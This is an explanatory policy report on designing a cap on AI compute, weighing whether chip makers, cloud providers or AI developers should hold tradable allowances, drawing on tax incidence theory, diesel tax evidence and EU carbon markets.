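# Who should hold compute allowances under a compute cap: chip makers, cloud providers or AI developers

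## What a compute cap limits and what an allowance permits

A compute cap limits the total computing power that a group of firms or countries may build or use for artificial intelligence in a given period. This computing power, or "compute", is used to train AI systems and then run them for users. A regulator divides the total into allowances, each a permit for one unit of compute. Firms must then surrender, or hand back, enough allowances to cover what they built or used. A firm with this legal duty is called a holder. The scheme is modelled on emissions trading, in which power stations and factories surrender permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. The designers of a compute cap must decide whether the holders should be the companies that design and make AI chips, the cloud providers that rent the chips out, or the AI developers that train and run models on them.

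### Units, and a worked case

The smallest unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single sum or multiplication inside a chip. But firms buy or rent chips, which differ in speed, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, converts every fleet into H100-equivalents, named after the most common Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip-hour is one H100-equivalent available to a user for one hour.

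US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The two measures mostly agree, because a chip's peak speed usually falls in proportion as the bit length rises. Both measure a chip's specified performance, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. Under a cap, that difference would matter commercially, because the conversion rate would determine how many allowances each chip model needs to run.

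Take a hypothetical firm, Developer D, which uses 100,000 H100-equivalents all year round.

| Source of D's chips | H100-equivalents | Chip-hours in the year | FLOP in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from a domestic cloud | 60,000 | 525.6 million | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| Rented from a foreign cloud | 25,000 | 219 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| D's own | 15,000 | 131.4 million | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| Total | 100,000 | 876 million | 1.3 × 10^27 |

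The chip-hours are the number of chips times the 8,760 hours in a year. Multiplying chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by the speed each chip achieves gives FLOP. The speed assumed in this case is 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about a fifth of an H100's peak in 8-bit arithmetic. D has roughly as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 103,000 H100-equivalents then and 1.74 million two years later.

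### Caps on stock, production and use, and thresholds

A cap on the stock of chips limits how many H100-equivalents may exist, or be installed, at one time. D counts as 100,000 against it whether its machines run constantly or sit idle. A cap on yearly use counts either D's 876 million chip-hours or its 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If D leaves a fifth of its chips idle, its FLOP fall by a fifth, but its chip-hours stay the same because the chips were still available to it.

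*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version, a "compute quota" on the amount of AI compute that chip makers may produce each year. It would not affect chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, five large designers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. Even if a quota had frozen production at that pace, the stock would have roughly doubled within a year. A production quota therefore slows growth, but only a cap on stock or use limits how much compute firms can run.

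A compute threshold is easily confused with a cap, but it is a different instrument. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then meet extra duties such as safety evaluations and incident reports. The Act doesn't limit a developer's total compute. D's yearly compute would cover about 126 training runs of that size, and none would trigger the presumption if D kept each one just under the threshold. A single run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would trigger it while using less than 2% of D's yearly compute.

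The term "compute cap" has more than one meaning in the literature. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft on which Andrea Miotti worked, uses "global compute cap" for a ban on developing AI systems above a set threshold. Sastry and colleagues also describe "compute caps" that work through physical limits on how many chips can be networked together. From here on, this report uses "cap" only for a limit on total compute.

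### One compliance year

Suppose a government caps yearly compute use, issues one allowance per chip-hour, and makes D the holder. Before the year begins, the regulator sets the total, say 131 billion chip-hours, the amount 15 million H100-equivalents provide in a year. The total can change from year to year. The cap in the EU's emissions trading system fell by about 38 million allowances a year to reach 1,816 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2020, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, a comparison of carbon markets. A compute cap could also fall each year, or it could rise more slowly than the industry would have grown without it.

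The regulator then auctions the allowances, gives them away, or does both. According to ICAP, California's carbon programme does both and also uses "free allocation with consignment", in which the recipient gets allowances free but has to put them up for sale at auction. Suppose D receives 500 million allowances free and buys 300 million at auction. By the summer it can see that it will run short, so it buys another 100 million from a rival with some to spare. The trade moves compute from one firm to the other without changing the total.

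After the year ends, D reports 876 million chip-hours, the regulator checks the figure, and D surrenders 876 million allowances. It has 24 million left, which it can save for next year if the rules permit. If D had not bought allowances in the summer, it would have been 76 million short. The regulator could then have fined D and also required it to surrender the missing allowances later (a make-good duty).

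Saving allowances calls for more caution with compute than with carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whether it is emitted this year or next, but better algorithms steadily lower the computing power that any given AI capability requires, as Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. An allowance that D saves for three years will therefore permit more AI when D surrenders it than it would have on the day of the auction.

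Several writers have proposed applying this cycle to AI. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes weighting permits by risk, so that safer developers pay less. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) aims mainly to reward efficient use of compute.

### Four roles behind one word

When people say that a firm "holds" allowances, they may mean that it receives them from the government, that it must surrender them, that it must report the compute they cover, or that it bears the cost through lower profits or higher bills. One firm can fill all four roles, as D did above, but the roles can also be split among firms.

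D rents 60,000 chips at home. A government could give D the allowances for these chips for free and still require the cloud provider to surrender allowances for them. D would then pass its allowances to the provider, or sell them and pay a higher rent. The provider might also do the reporting, since its billing system already records how many chips D had and for how long. If D raises its subscription prices to recover the expense, its customers pay part of it. Pass-through is the share of an allowance's cost that reaches the next buyer this way. The cloud provider is the holder here, even though D received the allowances and D's customers pay for some of them.

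Real schemes often split the roles. California requires fuel suppliers to surrender allowances for the fuel that people burn in cars and buildings, and motorists pay whatever the suppliers manage to add to the pump price. A firm can also be required to report without having to surrender anything. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that, under a US export rule of November 2026, exporters need no licence to ship advanced chips to certain countries for buyers headquartered in the United States, provided they report the shipments every month.

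### From chip designer to developer

The point of regulation is the stage of the supply chain whose firms must surrender allowances. Stages closer to chip making are upstream, and stages closer to developers' use of the chips are downstream.

Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025 by the five chip designers in Voronoi's chart. Google was second with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped between 132,000 and 226,000 each. Older sources put Nvidia's share above 90%, but that is its share of data-centre graphics processors, which exclude the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.

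Most chip designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry. For the most advanced AI chips, that foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's 2020 share of contract manufacturing for advanced chips at about 90%, with Samsung making the rest, though that figure is now old. TSMC in turn relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

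Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro then mount the chips on boards and in racks. More firms compete at this stage, and it makes chips harder to count because the first buyer may be an assembler that will never run them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, that the server reaches its final owner some time later, and that it then takes weeks or months more to start running in a data centre.

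The data-centre operator comes next, providing the building, power and cooling. It may own the chips, share ownership with outside investors, or house chips that belong to someone else. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Large models are trained in data centres of this size.

Cloud providers rent out computing power. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That share overstates how much they rent out, because Meta has no cloud business and Google keeps much of its compute for its own lab and products.

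Developers are at the far end of the supply chain. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with wide margins of error for Google and Meta. The total is about 6.1 million, or at most about two fifths of the world's stock. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Google designs chips, owns them, rents them out and trains models on them, so choosing who holds the allowances would partly mean choosing which Google department holds them.

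### Why compute is a candidate for a cap at all

To enforce a cap, a regulator has to find the chips, count them and keep them from firms that lack allowances. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits all three tasks because it is detectable, quantifiable and excludable. Eight H100s in a standard server draw 10.2 kilowatts, so D's fleet would need about 128 megawatts before cooling and networking, which is hard to hide from a power company. Officials can count chips and look up their specifications. Whoever physically holds a chip can cut off a user by unplugging it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm or a dataset that thousands of people have copied. The supply chain is also concentrated, so a regulator would have few firms to watch.

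The argument is stronger for hardware than for how people use it. From the outside, a data centre full of AI chips looks much like one that hosts ordinary websites. A regulator needs the operator's records to learn which customer ran which job, and that raises privacy problems. Training spread over many small sites would also be harder to detect. The paper has nineteen authors, several of them at OpenAI, which could itself hold allowances. Heim and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy in their summary of the paper.

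### Where matters stand

No government appears to have an aggregate compute cap in force as of late 2026. The closest to one was the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which allocated quantities of advanced chips to individual countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It set no limit on the United States itself, and the Commerce Department never enforced it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the department's rule of 16 November 2026 rescinds it and sets a new kind of threshold. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives a company from China, or from certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. ChinaTalk equates that with roughly 760 H100s. D has about 33 times as many chips abroad (25,000), but the rule would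 apply to them only if D or its ultimate parent were headquartered in one of those countries.

Diplomacy has not produced a cap either. Before the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November, American officials discussed ways for the two countries to warn each other of AI safety problems and share testing methods, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the result was an understanding about human control of military decisions.

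Whether a government should adopt a cap is a separate question from who should hold the allowances, and there are serious objections to adopting one. Sastry and colleagues, who discuss a production quota without endorsing it, expect it to raise prices, hurt users who already struggle to afford compute, and discourage investment in factories that take years to build. Heim and colleagues add that some dangerous systems may need little compute (the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^23 operations) and that central control over compute invites abuse. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, published in The Brussels Times, argues that a slowdown binding only American labs would be a unilateral handicap, and China has good reasons to refuse one that bound both sides.

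## Why the choice of holder might not matter, and when it does

Economists generally hold that a tax has the same effect whichever side of a market is legally required to pay it. A fuel tax, for example, costs drivers the same whether the filling station or the driver has to send the money to the government. If the same is true of compute allowances, it doesn't matter whether cloud providers or developers surrender them. Either way, developers would use the same amount of compute and pay the same for it in total, and cloud providers would earn the same from renting it out.

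### The equivalence argument

Suppose developers rent chips for $2.00 per chip-hour (all prices here are invented) before a government caps yearly compute use at 30% below its uncapped level. With less compute available, some developer is willing to pay $2.60 for the last chip-hour under the cap, and some cloud provider is willing to supply it for $1.60. They need an allowance to make the trade, so competition pushes the price of an allowance up to the difference, $1.00.

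If the cloud provider has to surrender the allowance, it charges $2.60 and spends $1.00 of that on the allowance. If the developer has to surrender it, the cloud provider can charge only $1.60, because the developer also has to spend $1.00 on the allowance.

| Who surrenders | Rent on the invoice | Developer pays in all | Cloud provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | $2.60 | $2.60 | $1.60 |
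| Developer | $1.60 | $2.60 | $1.60 |

Developer D, the hypothetical firm from the previous section, rents 60,000 chips at home, or 525.6 million chip-hours a year. If it continues to use them all, it pays $1.37 billion under either rule, $315 million more than before the cap. The cloud provider keeps $841 million, $210 million less than before.

*Tax Equivalences and their Implications* (Auerbach 2018) sets out the same result for taxes. A tax on sellers raises the supply curve by the amount of the tax, and a tax on buyers lowers the demand curve by the same amount. Sales fall to the same level in both cases, and only the posted price differs. The same reasoning applies to allowances because surrendering a $1.00 allowance for every chip-hour costs a firm the same as paying a $1.00 tax on it. However, the government sets the price under a tax and the quantity under a cap, and the market determines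 the other.

### How buyers and sellers share the cost

The developer pays 60 cents of the $1.00 in this example and the cloud provider pays 40 cents. The split depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly each side responds to price. A demand elasticity of 1 means that a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity that buyers want by 1%. With both elasticities written as positive numbers:

Buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

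The example assumes a supply elasticity of 1.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, so the buyers' share is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. A 30% rise in the developer's price cuts demand by 30%, and a 20% fall in the cloud provider's price cuts supply by the same 30% (1.5 × 20%).

*Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti, 2024) derives the formula by starting from a price p at which supply equals demand. A small tax dt changes the seller's price by dp, so the buyer pays p + dp + dt and the market balances when S(p + dp) = D(p + dp + dt). Solving for dp/dt gives the change in the seller's price per dollar of tax, which here is a loss of 40 cents, and the buyer pays the rest. The equation is the same whether the buyer or the seller sends the tax to the government.

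Whoever holds the allowances, the side that finds it harder to adjust pays more of the cap's cost. In the first year that would probably be the owners of chips, since they have already bought the hardware and would rather rent it out cheaply than leave it idle. In a rough parallel, Marion and Muehlegger found that only half of the US diesel tax reached consumers when refineries were running above 95% of capacity and could hardly produce more. Over several years cloud providers could buy fewer chips, so more of the cost would move to developers.

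The argument that the choice of holder doesn't matter has six premises. The duty to hold allowances must cover the same activity at either point in the supply chain, evasion must be equally easy, and administration must cost the same. No firm can be large enough to move the allowance price on its own, firms must be able to change the prices in their contracts, and they must not supply themselves. Auerbach points out that the choice between two equivalent taxes would be arbitrary without some difference between them in practice. Any good reason to prefer one holder must therefore depend on at least one of these premises being false.

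### Whether the duty covers the same compute

The $1.00 example covers only the chips that D rents at home. If domestic cloud providers surrender allowances for the compute they rent out, they cover 525.6 million of D's chip-hours. If D surrenders allowances for everything it uses, it covers 876 million, including hours on chips it owns or rents abroad. When domestic clouds are the holders, D could avoid the higher rent by moving work to a foreign cloud that still charges $2.00. That move would save D nothing if D were the holder and the regulator could see its foreign use.

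The equivalence holds less well for chip makers, because they sell chips rather than chip-hours. A chip that runs non-stop for five years provides 43,800 chip-hours, so a chip maker could in principle surrender 43,800 allowances when it sells the chip and add their cost to the price. Auerbach shows that taxes collected at different times can be equivalent if they have the same present value and everyone adjusts their saving to match. But with chips, someone would have to forecast five years of allowance prices, and buyers would pay upfront for hours they might never use.

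A duty on new chips would also miss the chips that firms already own. Auerbach argues that a new consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on existing wealth, because people will eventually spend that wealth. Similarly, a duty on using chips works like a duty on new chips plus a levy on existing ones. If only chip makers held allowances, owners of existing chips would avoid that levy, and their chips would probably rise in value because new ones would be scarcer.

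### Evasion, and the evidence from diesel taxes

Slemrod (2008) argues in *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?* that it matters who remits a tax in every real tax system, because some taxpayers can evade more easily than others and a system can cost more to run when one group remits than when another does. Under a compute cap, administrative costs would clearly differ depending on who holds the allowances, since a handful of chip designers are easier to monitor than all the developers who rent compute.

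The best evidence on evasion comes from American diesel taxes. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016) studies what happened when states changed which firms had to pay. Diesel goes from prime suppliers, who store it at large terminals, to regional distributors and then to filling stations, and states have collected their tax at all three stages. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2013), states changed the collection point 29 times between 1986 and 2006. Twenty-eight of the changes moved it upstream: fifteen from distributors to prime suppliers, eight from stations to distributors and five from stations straight to prime suppliers. The other change, in New Jersey, moved it downstream.

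The researchers compared monthly retail prices across states and over time, allowing for lasting differences between states, nationwide price movements, weather, unemployment and taxes in neighbouring states. They also estimated how the number of gallons on which firms paid tax changed when the collection point moved.

| Who pays the tax | Share of the tax that reaches the retail price | Taxed gallons, compared with collection from stations |
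|---|---|---|
| Filling stations | 88% | – |
| Distributors | 98% | 6.7% higher |
| Prime suppliers | 109% | 8.2% higher |

If the equivalence held, every row would be the same. Evasion explains the pattern well. Suppose stations owe 20 cents a gallon but hide one gallon in ten. They then pay an average of 18 cents a gallon, and competition stops them from adding much more than that to the price. When the state collects from a prime supplier that can hide very little, the pump price rises by nearly the full 20 cents. Wholesale prices fit this explanation. In states that collected from prime suppliers, wholesale prices rose more with the tax, and once Kopczuk and colleagues allowed for that rise, the extra effect on retail prices almost disappeared.

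The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. States didn't choose their collection points at random, although the researchers found few differences between the groups. The 109% estimate is statistically indistinguishable from full pass-through, and the change in taxed gallons when a state moved from distributors to prime suppliers is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One estimate is implausibly large, with the share of the tax reaching the retail price rising from about 68% to 136% in states that switched from stations to distributors. Direct tests are also rare. Joel Slemrod, one of the four researchers, calls the paper "perhaps the first empirical demonstration" of a case where the equivalence fails, in the University of Michigan's *UM Professor Joel Slemrod Published in the American Economic Journal*.

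Collecting a tax upstream doesn't prevent every kind of evasion. Diesel for heating is untaxed and chemically almost identical to road diesel, so suppliers could sell fuel to filling stations and report it as heating oil. When terminals had to start dyeing untaxed diesel red in October 1993, reported sales of road diesel rose 25–30% within the month. A compute cap that exempted certain uses or countries would create the same opportunity for chip makers because, like refineries and unlike filling stations, they don't know what customers do with their product.

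Evasion does more damage under a cap than under a tax. Evading a tax deprives the government of revenue, but hiding compute from a cap pushes total use above the limit. If holders of 131 billion allowances concealed 8% of their chip-hours, they would actually use about 142 billion. The price of allowances would also fall, because fewer firms would be trying to buy them.

Kopczuk and colleagues conclude from their model that the firms best at evading a tax should lobby for the government to collect it at their own stage of the supply chain. An industry that volunteers to hold the allowances may therefore be doing so because its compute is hard to check. They add that a firm that avoids a carbon tax by moving production to an unregulated country could upset the equivalence much as a firm that evades the tax could.

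### Nvidia's pricing power

In theory, even a dominant seller would pass the same share of the cost of allowances on to its customers whether it or they had to hold them. Kopczuk and colleagues show in an appendix that this equivalence survives market power. The seller's profit depends on how much it keeps per chip and how many chips customers buy at their full cost, including the allowance. Suppose an allowance costs $5,000 and Nvidia would choose to keep $30,000 per chip, so that the buyer's full cost is $35,000. Nvidia can charge $35,000 and buy the allowance itself, or charge $30,000 and leave the buyer to get it.

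The formula above assumes competition, so pricing power changes how the cost is divided. Stolper's *Who Bears the Burden of Energy Taxes* estimates that Spanish filling stations passed on between 70% and 120% of a diesel tax, and that stations with fewer rivals nearby passed on more. Nvidia could also pass on more or less than a competitive firm would, but in theory the amount would be the same under either holder.

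When allowances are traded, market power is one reason the choice of holder matters. If chip designers held the allowances under a cap on chip production, Nvidia would need about two thirds of them, based on its late-2025 share of shipments. A buyer that large can move the price, and Nvidia could stop AMD from expanding by buying more allowances than it needs. If AI developers instead held allowances for the compute they use, OpenAI would need the most, but only about 12% of the total at December 2025 levels. A regulator could limit how many allowances any firm may own, but the limit would have to be high enough for Nvidia to supply its customers.

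### Contracts that fix the price

The equivalence holds only if the rent falls from $2.60 to $1.60 when the duty moves from the cloud provider to the developer. Auerbach lists restrictions on price movements as one reason it can fail. Large developers often rent compute under contracts that run for several years, which could keep the rent from adjusting.

Suppose that D signed a three-year contract at $2.00 per chip-hour shortly before the cap, and that allowances cost $1.00 per chip-hour. If the cloud provider has to surrender the allowances, D still pays $2.00 and the provider keeps $1.00. If D has to surrender them, D pays $3.00 in total and the provider keeps the full $2.00. The choice of holder therefore determines which firm bears a cost of $525.6 million a year until the contract ends.

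The choice of holder also affects who cuts back. If the cloud provider holds the allowances, D's price doesn't change, so D has no reason to use less and customers without long contracts have to make more of the cuts. If D holds them, each chip-hour it uses takes up an allowance it could have sold for $1.00, so it might drop its least valuable jobs even though it has already paid for the chips. A contract clause that passes new regulatory costs on to the customer would make the two arrangements equivalent again, and a government could pass a law giving providers the same right under existing contracts.

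Prices can be slow to adjust even when no contract fixes them. Benzarti describes how Finland cut value-added tax on hairdressing by 14 percentage points in 2007. Only about half of the cut reached customers, but when the government reversed it, hairdressers passed on most of the increase. More than ten years later, their prices still differed from those of a comparison group by 3 to 5 percentage points. Across the EU between 1996 and 2015, prices responded four to five times as strongly to tax rises as to tax cuts.

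If cloud providers behaved like this, their customers would pay for every rise in the allowance price but miss some of the falls, while a developer that bought its own allowances would benefit from a fall at once. This is a weaker reason for the choice of holder to matter than the fixed contracts are, because a firm that rents 60,000 chips can negotiate a price that follows the allowance market, and someone buying a haircut can't. Small developers who pay list prices would be more exposed.

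### Firms that supply themselves

The equivalence also depends on two separate firms trading at a price that can adjust when the duty moves from one to the other. No such price exists when Google trains a model on chips that it designed and owns. If the law requires allowances for all compute, including compute that a firm provides to itself, Google bears the cost whichever of its departments surrenders them. But if cloud providers have to surrender allowances only for the compute they rent out, the cap does not cover Google's own training or D's 15,000 chips. D would then have a reason to buy chips instead of renting them.

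Covering in-house use closes this gap but leaves a competition problem. A cloud provider with its own AI lab would decide whether its scarce allowances went to that lab or to a rival developer renting its chips. It might refuse a rival's offer of $2.60 in order to slow the rival down. A developer that held its own allowances could take them to another provider, if one had spare chips.

### Free allowances and windfall profits

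In the examples so far, the government sells the allowances. If it gives them away instead, the recipient gains an allowance worth $1.00 per chip-hour, and the recipient doesn't have to be the holder. In the original example, where prices can adjust, the result for each chip-hour is as follows.

| Who first receives the allowance | Developer's net cost | Cloud provider's net revenue | Government revenue |
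|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $2.00 | $2.00 | – |
| Government sells it at auction | $2.60 | $1.60 | $1.00 |
| Cloud provider gets it free | $2.60 | $2.60 | $0 |
| Developer gets it free | $1.60 | $1.60 | $0 |

The figures stay the same whoever has to surrender the allowance. A cloud provider that got its allowances free would still charge for them, because it could sell each one for $1.00 instead of using it. On the chips that D rents, the provider would earn $315 million a year more than before the cap, which economists call a windfall profit because the provider did nothing to deserve it.

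European power companies made profits of this kind. The EU's emissions trading system began on 1 January 2005, and power companies received most of the allowances they needed for free (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006, *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*). Electricity prices rose significantly after the system started (Sijm, Hers and Wetzelaer, *Options to address concerns regarding EU ETS–induced increases in power prices*). Early estimates, based partly on observed prices and partly on market models, suggested that companies passed on between 40% and 100% of the market value of their allowances, or €3 to €18 per megawatt-hour. The range is wide partly because other factors were also raising electricity prices in those years. Even at the low end of the range, customers were paying for allowances that the companies had received for free.

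How free allowances affect the prices customers pay depends on how the government allocates them. If it bases them on past output, a firm can't get more by selling more, so it charges customers the full value of the allowances it uses. If it bases next year's allowances on this year's sales, each extra sale brings the firm more free allowances, and competition pushes customer prices down towards their old level. Compute use grows so fast that shares based on past years would soon be out of date, so regulators would be under pressure to update them. Updating would shrink firms' windfall, but it would also reward them for using more of the compute that the cap is meant to limit, and their competition for that compute would raise the price of allowances.

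Under a cap on chip production, if designers received free allowances in proportion to their past sales, Nvidia would get about two thirds of them. Nvidia would then sell fewer chips than without the cap, at a higher price, and keep the gain from the higher price. The government could collect that money itself by auctioning the allowances. If it instead gave them to developers but still required Nvidia to surrender them, developers would sell their allowances to Nvidia and use the proceeds to help pay for its more expensive chips.

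## What fuel, carbon and refrigerant quotas show about upstream and downstream holders

Governments that cap carbon dioxide have also had to choose who should hold the allowances, and economists have argued about the choice since the 1990s. In an upstream scheme, fuel suppliers surrender allowances for the carbon in the fuel they sell, while in a downstream scheme, the firms that burn the fuel surrender allowances for what they emit. If a power station burns enough gas to release a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, either the gas supplier or the power station's operator must surrender a million allowances, depending on the scheme.

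"Upstream" and "downstream" only make sense within a particular supply chain, as Mansur (2012) points out in *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy*. In road transport, "upstream" usually means the oil refinery and "downstream" the vehicle. In electricity, "upstream" can mean the power station and "downstream" the retailer that sells its power. Similarly, a cloud provider is downstream of Nvidia but upstream of Developer D.

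### How many firms the regulator has to watch

The usual argument for an upstream scheme is that it covers more emissions while regulating fewer firms. Mansur counts about 150 refineries in the United States, which supply some 390 wholesale terminals, 105,000 filling stations and 244 million vehicles. *Using Emissions Trading to Regulate U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Fischer, Kerr and Toman, 1998) recommends an upstream scheme for this reason. A regulator could count gas as it enters interstate pipelines, crude oil as it enters refineries and coal as it leaves mines or processing plants. It would then oversee fewer than 2,000 firms instead of tens of millions of cars, boilers and furnaces.

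But regulating further upstream doesn't always mean regulating fewer sites. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, found 1,438 operating coal mines in the United States and 1,470 coal-fired generating units, so taxing power stations would have been no harder than taxing mines. The country also had almost 450,000 gas wells, although the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production. They recommend taxing each fuel at the point between extraction and use where it is easiest to cover nearly all of it. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* estimates that a government could cover about 80% of American greenhouse gas emissions this way with fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, and almost 90% at modest extra cost.

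A handful of designers supply most AI chips, a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, and five developers use a large share of it. A regulator who cares mainly about the largest users could therefore regulate a small number of companies at any of these stages. Assigning allowances to chip designers would clearly reduce the number of holders only if the cap also had to cover the many small firms that each rent a few chips.

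Williams (2012), in *Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"*, adds that upstream duties have a political advantage, because they make it harder for governments to exempt influential industries or owners of old equipment, as they often do. A rule for individual vehicles can leave out old cars, but a duty on refineries covers the petrol that both old and new cars use. A duty on chip makers would have the opposite effect, because it would leave out every chip they have already sold.

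### Savings that an upstream rule misses

The main cost of regulating upstream is that firms further down the chain lose some of their reasons to cut emissions. Mansur writes a firm's emissions as the product of its output (q), the carbon in its fuel per unit of output (F) and the fraction of that carbon it releases (r):

Emissions = q × F × r

A firm that pays for its actual emissions gains by producing less, switching fuel or capturing carbon before it leaves the chimney. If its supplier pays for the carbon in the fuel instead, the firm still gains from the first two but gets nothing for capturing carbon. After the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act put a price on sulphur dioxide emissions, many American power stations installed scrubbers, which remove the gas from the smoke. Charging for the sulphur in coal instead would have been an expensive mistake, because it would have encouraged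 them only to buy cleaner coal.

The regulator has to weigh these lost savings against the cost of monitoring. In Mansur's model, it picks the stage of the chain with the lowest total of:

Extra cost of cutting emissions + (number of firms × cost of monitoring each firm)

Suppose monitoring a vehicle costs $100 a year and monitoring a refinery costs $1 million. Both figures are invented, and Mansur assumes equal costs for simplicity. Monitoring all vehicles would then cost $24.4 billion a year, and monitoring all refineries would cost $150 million. Regulating vehicles would be worthwhile only if drivers had ways of capturing carbon that saved more than the difference, and they have almost none. Cheaper sensors and record-keeping can change the answer by making downstream monitoring more practical.

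Under a compute cap, the equivalent of a scrubber is anything that lets the buyer of a chip use less compute. D could switch its chips off when it has no valuable work for them, or retire them early. If Nvidia has already surrendered allowances for the chips' lifetime use, neither choice frees an allowance that D can sell. Monitoring D would add little to the cost of its compute. An audit costing $5 million a year would add about 0.6 cents to each of D's 876 million chip-hours.

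Mansur's full model also includes leakage. When a cap raises prices at one stage of the chain, unregulated foreign firms at that stage sell more, so the regulator does best to choose a stage where they can't easily expand. This favours putting the duty on chip makers. A foreign cloud with spare capacity could take over D's jobs within weeks, while a foreign rival to Nvidia would need a chip design, an advanced factory and several years. However, the duty would have to cover exported chips too. If it covered only domestic sales, a cloud provider could avoid the cost by installing its new chips abroad.

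Mixed schemes can make two holders surrender allowances for the same activity. In Mansur's example, a refinery surrenders allowances for fuel oil, then sells it to a power station that surrenders allowances for burning it. Metcalf and Weisbach found a similar problem within a single stage, because refineries often swap stocks and taxing every transfer would tax the same oil twice. AI chips also change hands several times between the designer, the server maker and the data centre. A rule requiring allowances for sales would have to specify which sale counts, and any later requirement for use would have to exempt chips already covered.

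### Europe's two carbon markets

The European Union runs a downstream emissions trading scheme and is preparing an upstream one. The downstream scheme, the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), covers about 40% of the EU's emissions, according to the European Commission's *On the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). The Commission's *Technical information* (2025) lists the holders in 2024 as 393 aircraft operators, 3,313 shipping companies, and 8,704 power stations, factories and other installations.

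Of these installations, 4,872, or more than half, emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year each. Even at that limit, they would together produce less than 12% of the emissions from all the installations. EU countries may therefore exempt small installations if they apply other measures to them. Fifteen countries did so in 2024, removing 621 installations whose combined emissions were 0.3% of those from the installations that stayed in. If developers held the allowances, a compute cap could use a similar size limit, but it would have to stop firms from splitting their work among subsidiaries to stay below it.

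The administrative cost of regulating thousands of emitters has been modest. *The (Ir)relevance of Transaction Costs in Climate Policy Instrument Choice (2014)* puts this cost at €28 million to €81 million a year for several climate policies in Germany. That came to 6 to 18 cents per regulated tonne in 2011, less than 2% of the price of an EU allowance. The paper argues that differences in these costs should not decide which policy a government picks.

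Upstream collection does seem cheaper, though. Coria and Jaraitė (2015), in *Carbon Pricing*, studied Swedish firms that both paid the carbon dioxide tax and took part in the EU ETS. Monitoring, reporting and verification cost less under the tax, which Sweden collects upstream, than under the ETS for firms with similar emissions. But one policy is a tax and the other is a trading scheme, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulating upstream.

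The European Commission reports that operators responsible for over 99% of the EU ETS's emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. Nine countries fined 31 installations for surrendering too few allowances. These figures mostly show whether firms surrendered allowances for the emissions they reported, so they are less informative about emissions that firms hid. Independent verifiers check the reports before regulators see them, but the regulators' own scrutiny varies. Germany analysed 27% of installations' reports in detail, and Sweden 5%.

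Europe's upstream scheme, ETS2, will cover heating, road fuel and small industry. Fuel suppliers will have to report the emissions from the fuel they sell and surrender matching allowances. The Commission originally set a cap of 1.04 billion tonnes for 2027, not far below the 1.21 billion allowances for the existing scheme in 2026. No government could plausibly require every household with a boiler or a car to hold allowances, so an upstream duty was the only practical way to cap these emissions. California's carbon programme already places the duty for motor fuel on suppliers.

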